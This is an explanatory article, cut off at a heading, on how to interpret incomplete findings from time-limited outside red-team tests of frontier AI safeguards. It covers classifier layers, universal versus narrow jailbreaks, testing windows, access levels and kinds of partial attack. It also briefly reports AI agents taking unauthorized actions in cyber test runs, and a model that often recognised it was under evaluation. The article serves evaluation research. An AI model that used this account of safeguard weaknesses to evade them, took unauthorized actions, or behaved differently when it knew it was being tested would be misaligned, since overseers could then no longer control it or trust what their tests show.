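# Interpreting and reporting incomplete findings from time-limited AI safety evaluations

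## Background: outside testing of AI safeguards before release

Companies that build the most advanced AI models often let specialists from government institutes, non-profit groups and security firms attack a new model before its public release. In this work, called red teaming, the specialists try to get the model to help with things it should refuse, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Most red teaming is done as a time-limited evaluation, which ends on a preset date or at a preset budget regardless of what the testers have found. Sometimes the testers have got past the model's safeguards by then, but sometimes they have only a partly developed attack, and it is much less clear what that shows about the model.

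### Safeguards

A model's safeguards are everything that stops it from giving dangerous help once it is in use. They are distinct from the model itself, as two releases by the developer Anthropic in June 2026 illustrate. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same weights, the learned numbers that make a model what it is. According to their system card (a developer's published report on a model's testing), Mythos 5 was for vetted organizations that defend critical software, while Fable 5 was for everybody and had additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. An attacker who got through Fable 5's safeguards could therefore, in principle, use it to do anything Mythos 5 can do.

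*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these defenses as layers. If a user asks for help breaking into a computer network, the model may refuse, because Anthropic has trained it to decline dangerous requests. If it doesn't refuse, smaller AI systems called classifiers watch the conversation as it happens and block it when the request or the model's output looks harmful. In Anthropic's own apps, a triggered classifier sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted into the same fallback. The last layer is monitoring, in which Anthropic reviews past use for patterns of misuse. Rules about who gets access, such as the vetting for Mythos 5, are also a safeguard.

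Anthropic sets the classifiers to trigger on many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. This matters for interpreting test results because an attacker can get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic says this happened in the days after the launch, when researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. It restored Fable 5 on July 1. When Anthropic tried other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but anyone with access to those other models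 could repeat the comparison.

Safeguards also vary in strength with the subject of the request. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that developers defend some models far better against requests about biological weapons than against other malicious requests. Test results on one subject are therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same model in the same week.

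### Jailbreaks, and why testers want universal ones

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin or a little beyond it, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful requests with one method. The AI Security Institute also calls an attack universal if it works across a range of malicious requests on a given model, even if it doesn't work on other models. The institute looks at the quality of the answers too, which matters because a garbled answer doesn't help an attacker much. The universal jailbreaks it found produced forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

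Testers aim for universal jailbreaks mainly because serious misuse is a long project. In its risk assessments for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers whether a model could help someone through many difficult steps, rather than whether it would answer one harmful question. Someone using narrow jailbreaks would have to find a new one whenever the project moved on, but would need to find a universal jailbreak only once. Finding a narrow jailbreak also reveals little, because they are so common. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model impervious to jailbreaks, and expects people to find many minor ones in its models.

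By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so the existence of one was no longer very informative. The amount of skilled work the attack took still differed between models, so the time a tester gets has become very important to the result.

Testers set a success criterion before they start. A full attack meets that criterion, which usually means it is a reliable universal jailbreak. Partial progress is a demonstrated step toward a full attack.

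### The testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. The UK government, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. To stress-test safeguards, AISI staff pose as attackers, with the developer's cooperation.

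Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the relevant documents use the older name. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets, and has no permanent leader. Two former officials also told the AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worries people who want its findings to be independent. The center still has wide reach among developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic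 had worked with the center since the Biden administration.

Testing groups outside government are more varied. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. It grew out of Beth Barnes's decision to leave OpenAI in 2022. She told TIME she left partly because she felt a neutral third party should be developing such tests. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. FAR.AI is a non-profit research group whose work includes direct attacks on safeguards. More specialized groups include Irregular, which assesses AI systems' skill at cyberattacks, and SecureBio, which tests their knowledge of virology.

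These names are not interchangeable in a system card. METR's work on Mythos 5, for example, concerned whether the model could automate AI research, so it is no evidence either way about whether Fable 5's classifiers can be bypassed. Auditing is a broader term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for outside assessment of a company's safety and security practices, and testing one model's safeguards would be only part of that.

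### Who pays, who grants access, who publishes

Governments fund AISI and CAISI, while private testers often take money from the developer whose model they are testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is unusually open about the terms. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, though some decline it. No payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct conflict of interest but leaves a subtler one, because the developer also decides whom to invite next time.

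Safety testing depends on companies choosing to work with outsiders, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) pointed out. In September 2026, AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Governments can also obstruct testing. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that later that month the White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. By October 11, it had dropped its request that developers hold back unreleased models from the British, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

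The American government has no firm right to access either. A presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework for evaluating those models is voluntary, and the White House planned to show its details only to participating companies, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most significant models and their safeguards, with its own staff working alongside the testers. The promise is substantial, but it does not give testers a right to access or to more time if they need it.

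Publication also depends heavily on the developer. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and must get its written approval before they publish. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the assessor's own work product. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular.

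Governments have more freedom to publish, but they use it unevenly. AISI published its own evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, including its safeguards, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarized it. CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The only public record of many outside tests is therefore a passage in the system card, which the developer writes.

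### The course of a test

A pre-release test starts with an agreement on confidentiality and scope. The developer then decides what it wants to learn and which attackers to consider, picks testers to match, and chooses which version of the model to give them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes these steps, and its discussion of model versions is the most useful part for interpreting a result.

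A model is still changing while outsiders test it before release. Testing an early snapshot without safety measures can show what the model is capable of, but not much about how safe the finished product will be. A later version with refusals and surrounding protections is a more realistic target, though it may still lack the enforcement and misuse detection that operate in public use. Only the released product has all of these safeguards, and by then the public is using it. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. OpenAI has also supplied early versions with fewer protections, and has let some testers read the model's written reasoning. A report that testers "had access to the model" could refer to any of these arrangements.

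Testers then attack the safeguards and record what they tried, what the model produced and how serious they judge it to be. They pass these findings to the developer to fix. AISI regards this joint work of finding and repairing weaknesses as a key part of its role. Repairs can be fast, as when Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two and a half weeks of the Amazon report. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change.

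That repair came after launch, but developers also fix safeguards during pre-launch testing, and each fix changes the system being tested. Testers may have to restart a nearly finished attack from an earlier stage, and a fix made in the last days of a test may get little outside scrutiny before release. When the test ends, the developer weighs the results along with its own, decides whether to launch, and summarizes the outside work in the system card. At Anthropic, outside evaluators' findings inform the risk assessment and the launch decision, but the evaluators have no veto.

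### Why tests end unfinished

A tester's access window, the period in which it can use the model, may last days or weeks, and the time spent testing can be much shorter. The developer's launch plans largely determine when the window closes, but nobody can schedule how long an attack will take to develop. A tester may get one forbidden answer early and then need much longer to make the method work reliably across a class of requests without making the model's answers worse. Any of these stages can go quickly or stall, and the tester may find it hard to predict which will happen.

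Time limits on testing mattered less when safeguards were weak and an expert could break them in minutes. As safeguards improve and attacks take hours or longer, a testing period that was once long enough can end partway through an attack. Unfinished results are therefore partly a sign of progress. But "no universal jailbreak found" is equally true of a model that resisted every attack and of one that testers would have fully broken with another afternoon of work. Fable 5 launched with documented partial progress toward a universal jailbreak.

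Even a finished test supports only modest conclusions. AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported similar doubts just as Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their use of outside evaluators. An incomplete finding, a result whose significance depends on work the tester had no time to do, is harder still to use. Someone has to judge what it is evidence of, especially how close the testers came to breaking the safeguards. Someone also has to describe it to people who cannot see the attack, without implying either that the safeguards held or that they were broken. Because the model may be in public use within days, decisions are also needed on whether to continue testing and what the developer will do if the attack then succeeds.

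## How long outside testers get

Published accounts of a pre-release test usually give a single figure for time, such as "7 days" or "three weeks". That figure can refer to any of four quantities, and a reader who confuses them can badly overestimate how hard the testers attacked the model.

### Four ways to count the time

The longest measure of testing time is the period from the day a tester first receives the model to the day it is released to the public. The access window can be shorter, because a developer may cut off access before launch. The number of days worked is usually smaller still, since testers take weekends off and sometimes wait for a usable version. Expert hours are the total working time of all the skilled testers on a team, so a large team can log many of them even in a short window.

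METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 shows how much these can differ. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen that collects such figures from public documents, gives the dates. METR received its first checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development, on July 10. It shared preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. METR therefore had 28 days before launch. The public record doesn't make clear whether its access ended with the preliminary results, after about 22 days, or continued for up to 28. METR describes the evaluation as taking three weeks, or roughly 15 working days. Calculating expert hours also requires the size of the team, since 15 eight-hour days come to 120 hours for one tester and 600 for five.

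Other accounts are unclear about the same distinctions. The system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models lists 15 days for METR's work, while METR reported three weeks. Both could be right if OpenAI counted working days. CAISI had one week to test Claude Opus 4.5, including "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", so someone who knew only about the week might assume twice as much red-teaming as took place.

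### Documented windows

miclchen researched the collection with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then made spot checks and corrections, and tells readers who need verified figures to go to the originals. The post quotes those originals, which makes it more useful than a bare list, but its entries in the table below are second-hand. The entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The last two come directly from the developers, in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

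| Model and release date | Tester | Reported time | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Evaluation period | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Time to evaluate | Charnock and colleagues |
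| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Evaluation period | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing period | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Access window | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Working days available | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Access window | miclchen |
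| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days (April 2–9) | Assessment period | miclchen |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Testing behind the interim results | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Testing period | OpenAI |

All of these periods are shorter than four working weeks. The two most recent are among the shortest, but that is weak evidence of a trend because developers often don't disclose how long a test lasted, and the table can include only disclosed durations. For example, the Astra card gives Apollo's three days but no duration for SecureBio's biology tests or Irregular's cyber tests, although it includes detailed results for both.

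The table also mixes different kinds of work. METR and Apollo were not attacking safeguards, and much of their work can use tasks prepared before the model arrives. Three days may be enough to run such tasks but too short to learn much from them. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning often identified the situation as an evaluation. Because of this and the limited time, Apollo believes the low rates of misbehavior it saw are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Earlier in the year, it had declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6. Short access is a bigger problem for testers attacking safeguards, because they have to work out much of the attack on the system itself.

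### What a day of access is worth

Two teams with the same number of days can have very different opportunities, partly because the system they are testing can change. Trajectory Labs, one of the companies Anthropic brought in to attack Fable 5's cyber safeguards, had a working attack on one task against an earlier version, then needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. If AISI had faced a change of that size during its two or three days, it might have had nothing to report.

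AISI received the final launch version of the cyber safeguards, but testers who wait for that version tend to get little time before launch. Most of the smaller testing companies instead used an older model (Claude Opus 4.8) with very similar safeguards. This allows earlier testing, but the results may not carry over. Anthropic acknowledges this uncertainty for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, because part of the defense is specific to each model.

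Technical limits also matter. Participants in the bounty could not reach the model through an API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic let its own automated attacker go back because real attackers can. Its card lists both restrictions among the reasons for limited confidence in the bounty's results. Apollo had three days with Astra, but had high-throughput access and visible reasoning for only two of them. It also could not see the written reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's rate of test awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

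Testers also need less time if they already know how the safeguards fit together. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, details of the safeguards' design, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. This information makes a short test more productive, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, because an attack that took a well-informed institute ten hours might take an outsider much longer.

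Outside testers almost never see a model's internals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare the usual evaluation, based only on inputs and outputs, to doing biology without a microscope. With access to the model's internal activity, evaluators could look for harmful capabilities that don't show up in its answers during testing. But remote access of this kind creates new opportunities to steal or tamper with the model. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises but don't consider that feasible at present.

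Being limited to the ordinary interface is less of a handicap in jailbreak testing than it sounds, because most real attackers can't see inside the model either. But real attackers have months to work, and giving testers deeper access is one way to make up for their having only days.

### Levels of access

Since "access" can mean many things, Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary. They wrote it for tests of dangerous capabilities, but most of it also applies to tests of safeguards. They describe any access arrangement by what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

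| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs, including written reasoning; use versions without refusal training; switch classifiers on and off | Minimal: system prompt, topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models that pose low risk |
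| AL2 | Grey-box: also retrain the model on the evaluator's data, see the probabilities behind its outputs, and see classifier responses | Substantial: also the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: also full access to internal activity and to the classifiers themselves | Comprehensive: also full internal test reports and the thresholds at which classifiers trigger | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or when the release decision depends on the results |

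Every level in the time column requires at least 20 business days, so none of the tests in the earlier table reached even AL1, whatever else the testers received. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 "best practice", but that phrase comes from European rules and does not describe what developers usually do. They say that evaluators get days rather than weeks, and they found no developer that appeared to have given more than 20 business days.

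A single label can also hide different levels of access on different dimensions. AISI and CAISI have received classifier scores, which belong to AL2, yet their documented testing windows fall far short of AL1. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may mix levels in this way, but when a finding is incomplete, it is much more useful to know the level on each of the three dimensions. A tester who ran out of time despite knowing the classifiers in detail is in a different situation from one who spent the same days working out what the classifiers were.

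The dimensions also affect each other. Detailed documents help little if evaluators have no time to read them. Seeing output probabilities can partly make up for a short window, because evaluators then need fewer samples to get statistically reliable results. That helps in measuring how often a model does something, but probably helps less in devising an attack, where the difficulty is usually finding a method that works at all. Charnock and colleagues argue, however, that one form of access can't really replace another, and that evaluators typically need more time to use deeper access.

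### The 20-day recommendation

The 20-business-day figure comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. As miclchen quotes it, Appendix 3.4 calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Charnock and colleagues treat this as a requirement on companies that sign the Code, although the quoted wording is weaker. They concede that the Code leaves room for disagreement about what access is appropriate.

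AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, uses the same number more cautiously. In the passage miclchen quotes, it says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for all the stages of evaluating a substantially novel system. A developer could therefore argue that a modest update needs less time, but that would be harder to argue for Fable 5, because AISI had to adapt its methods substantially to a new kind of test.

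The United States planned a similar period. Under the executive order of June 2026, the White House was to create a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government 30 days (about 21 working days) before wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. OpenAI executives said later that month that the process did not exist yet.

These numbers aren't directly comparable because they measure different periods. The American figure runs to the launch date, whereas the European one is meant as time for evaluators to do their work. For example, METR first got access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before its release, which meets the European minimum if the days are counted to launch. But METR says its work took three weeks, which is about a week short of that minimum.

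Neither count determines the number of testers. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing, under which a longer window always means more expert hours. But at eight hours a day, one person working for 20 days puts in 160 hours, while ten people working for four days put in 320. The larger team may still achieve less, because some steps in developing an attack depend on the results of earlier ones and can't be done in parallel. A useful report would give both the days and the total hours worked.

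### The argument over short windows

Charnock and colleagues describe developers' reasons for keeping testing windows short. A short window fits a release schedule and doesn't tie up the staff who supervise outside testers. Every extra person with deep access could leak trade secrets or, worse, a working method for getting past the classifiers. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that evaluators test something quite different from what the public gets. Even a quick test provides some assurance, because it can catch obvious weaknesses.

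Charnock and colleagues reply that short evaluations often catch only obvious weaknesses. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods, build the software a particular test needs, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. More time would also protect developers from false alarms, since evaluators could check an alarming result before reporting it. For security, companies can use safeguards from other industries that let in auditors: accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, confidentiality agreements, and access through an interface that never exposes the model itself. A dedicated contact person and standard terms would reduce the burden on staff.

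These measures deal with security and staffing reasonably well but do little about launch dates, and Charnock and colleagues do not estimate what a four-week delay would cost a developer. The changing model is also a real difficulty, but it is as much a reason to avoid late changes as to avoid long windows. Testers could learn how the system behaves from an early version, then get a guaranteed period on the final one during which the developer changes nothing. Trajectory Labs' five days of adaptation suggest that this last period would have to be longer than the two or three days AISI had on Fable 5.

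### When the UK institute got no window

A tester can also get no time, as happened to AISI with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. At least one other outside partner tested that model, according to Anthropic's system card.

Anthropic gave little public explanation. It said the model was available only to a set of US organizations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected US organizations, yet AISI had still tested it. Relations had been under some strain. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, across 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened containment. Ticong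 reports both events but no evidence that one led to the other. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and other companies, though people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall.

Politico reported on September 24 that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked for American review to come before AISI's tests. According to Stan, a senior official explained that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the developers are American companies. The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested Mythos 5 by the time the model was released in June, and the system card OpenAI published on September 3 includes AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra. The official's claim holds for those two models only if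 American testers went first both times.

The security argument has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in software gives everyone who has it a head start, so a government might reasonably want to patch its own systems first. But if the Americans test first and the launch date is fixed, each day they spend on review leaves the British one day less.

It is uncertain how many models AISI missed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the White House request to these three models, but neither company had confirmed withholding them when the story appeared. A system card with no AISI findings is therefore now ambiguous, because the institute may have found nothing worth including or may never have had the model.

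The White House changed course in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan (2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" the UK would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

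## What counts as an incomplete finding

A finding is incomplete if its meaning depends on work the tester had no time to do. To apply that definition, readers need to know what the tester was trying to achieve. The usual goal is a universal jailbreak, but researchers and developers define that term differently.

### Definitions of a universal jailbreak

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak very strictly, as a procedure, either automatic or trivially easy for a person to follow, that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. One refusal or noticeably worse answer would disqualify it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), has a similar definition: anything that lets a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were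 absent. But in the system card for the same models, Anthropic requires only that the method unblock "most or all cyber tasks".

OpenAI starts with a looser test. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), private testers had to produce forbidden output on "multiple examples". OpenAI treated this as a first screening and then tried the attacks on longer tasks.

An attack that works on 80% of requests could therefore be a full attack for Anthropic and only partial progress for Clymer and colleagues. A strict definition of a full attack suits a formal safety argument, while a loose one suits a developer that wants to hear about problems early. Both are reasonable, but "partial progress" means little to a reader who doesn't know which definition the tester used.

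### Eight kinds of finding

| Finding | Work that would complete it | What a reader can infer now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | Trying the approaches the tester didn't get to | The methods tried failed in the time available |
| Works on some requests but not the whole class | Trying the method on the other requests and adapting it where it fails | Those requests are exposed, but wider exposure is unproven |
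| Works on short tasks but not long ones | Completing a long task from start to finish | The model will give some dangerous answers, but may not assist with a whole project |
| Beats some safeguard layers but not all | Getting past every layer with one attack | Protection against this attack depends on the remaining layers |
| Works unreliably | Measuring the success rate over many attempts, and raising it | A persistent attacker may succeed if nothing stops the retries |
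| Shown only on an earlier version | Repeating the attack on the released version | The earlier version was vulnerable, and the released one may be |
| Full attack whose fix nobody re-tested | Trying the attack and variants of it on the repaired system | The old safeguards failed, and the strength of the new ones is unknown |
| Test abandoned or declined | Resuming the test, or holding it | An abandoned test gives a minimum, and a declined one gives no evidence |

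An attack that falls short in breadth, task length, layers or reliability counts as partial progress. Real findings often fall short in more than one of these ways.

### Attacks that fall short

Trajectory Labs found jailbreaks for several simple cyber tasks while testing Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic reports that these jailbreaks did not generalize to other tasks. The phrase "works on three tasks" could describe a method that failed on other requests, and so is probably narrow, or one whose breadth is unknown because the tester ran out of time before trying it on others.

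Long tasks are harder for an attacker than single answers. In an agentic task, the model runs software tools and reads the results over many steps, so the classifiers have repeated chances to intervene and more evidence as the task goes on. 10a Labs, another company that tested these safeguards, found that the classifiers detected the broader pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared together. An attack can therefore get an answer to every question on a list and still fail on a project made up of similar questions. AISI's result on Fable 5 at launch was mainly of this kind.

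Testing of GPT-5 in 2025 produced several attacks that beat only some of the layers. AISI found jailbreaks that overcame the model's trained refusals without making its answers worse, but OpenAI reports that a separate monitor flagged the output. FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week on the same model. It found a general technique that bypassed some layers, and a possible attack that got past the monitoring system but substantially degraded the answers. To demonstrate a full attack, a tester has to show a single attack that gets past every layer without degrading the answers. Adding partial results together doesn't show that such an attack is close, because the changes that hide a request from a monitor may be the same ones that spoil the answer.

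Unreliable attacks are easy to confuse with narrow ones. OpenAI tested the best of its automatically discovered jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model reproduces known software vulnerabilities. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model succeeded 83.0% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the attack barely affected the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model succeeded 10.0% of the time, and further fixes reduced this to 0%.

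An attack success rate of 10% could mean that the attack always works on a tenth of the tasks, or that it works a tenth of the time on every task. In the first case, an attacker with any other task will fail however often they try, while in the second they only have to keep trying. Testers can tell the two cases apart by attempting each task many times, but they may not have enough time to do so.

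### Attacks on a version that has since changed

Trajectory Labs also got Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. Adapting the attack to the launch configuration took five days, and until then the result applied only to safeguards that nobody would be using. Even afterwards, the finding was incomplete because the model behind the safeguards was Opus 4.8, not Fable 5.

A developer's fix can also leave a finding incomplete, even when the attack is finished. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic settings. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but it says a configuration issue in the version it provided left AISI unable to verify the final setup. The final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from OpenAI's other outside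 testing campaigns. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether AISI's jailbreak, or a close variant of it, would still have worked.

Re-testing also has limits, because it is much easier to verify that a known attack is blocked than that the weakness behind it is gone. AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

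### Tests with little or nothing to report

A result of "nothing found" is sometimes complete. One of Anthropic's partners, unnamed in the system card, sent Fable 5 a fixed list of harmful single-turn cyber requests, both unmodified and with 30 public jailbreaks. The model complied with none of them. The partner finished the list, so the result is complete for the requests and jailbreaks it tested. By contrast, 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task without success. That result is incomplete because the search was open-ended, and more time or a new technique might have changed the outcome.

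An abandoned test can still produce useful findings. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes a test by the security company 0DIN that ended early when Anthropic suspended Fable 5, three days after launch. 0DIN had found that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on the model, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall treats the 11 as a minimum. The drop from 91 probably reflects a real improvement, but the unfinished count makes it look larger than it is. The totals also don't show how much each jailbreak unlocked.

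A declined test, as with Mythos 5.1, produces no finding. It belongs in the table only because a reader could take the missing result to mean that the test found no problems.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic grades jailbreaks as minor, narrow harmful or universal. The grade depends on which requests the classifiers are supposed to stop, and Anthropic's later post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards sorts these requests by risk. Low-risk requests include scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Many of these fall within the safety margin, and a jailbreak that unlocks only requests in that margin is minor. Developing an exploit is high-risk, and writing ransomware is prohibited. A jailbreak that unlocks one specific behavior of either kind is narrow harmful, and Anthropic usually considers it low to moderate in severity.

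An attack's breadth is separate from its completeness. Trajectory Labs' Firefox attack was narrow but complete, because the model carried out the whole task. The technique Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5 was also complete, although Anthropic grades it as minor. AISI's GPT-5.5 attack was universal and complete, whereas its Fable 5 attack was meant to be universal but was still under development at launch. Anthropic's draft severity scale also has a separate axis for breadth.

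Confusing the two scales can lead readers to underrate or overrate a finding. A half-built universal jailbreak may unlock no more today than a narrow one does, so a reader might dismiss it as narrow, but its reach could grow suddenly if the tester solves one remaining problem. A reader might also mistake a narrow jailbreak for the beginning of a universal one, when many narrow jailbreaks rely on a peculiarity of one task and can't be extended. The best evidence that a jailbreak could become broad is that the same method has already worked, unmodified, on requests that have little in common.

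### Tests with a known number of steps

Unfinished results are easier to describe when the evaluators have designed the task's steps themselves. AISI tests models' hacking skills in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with planted weaknesses. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

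The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5, completed the whole range in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs raise Mythos Preview's average, so the seven unfinished ones must have averaged about 18 steps, little more than half the range.

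These figures have a clear meaning because everyone can agree on what step 18 is and how many steps follow it. They also depend on AISI's budget of up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with a larger budget.

Even when the number of steps is known, it doesn't show how hard the remaining ones are. In "Doing Life", a newer range with some basic defenses, the furthest any model had got by June 2026 was step 21 of 23. That is 91% of the steps, but the last two may be much harder than the average step. Where a model gets stuck also affects what its failure shows. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range about industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure didn't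 necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. By the time of the Mythos 5 system card, AISI was reporting that Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Jailbreak testers have no such list of steps. They work out the path as they go, and one good idea can replace a week of planned work, while a promising approach can fail. AISI knows that each of its ranges has a solution because it planted one, but nobody can be sure in advance that a particular approach to a jailbreak leads anywhere. A tester can report recognizable milestones, for example that an attack produces single answers but fails on long tasks. However, "halfway to a universal jailbreak" has no agreed meaning, because nobody knows how long the whole path is.

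### Three hard cases

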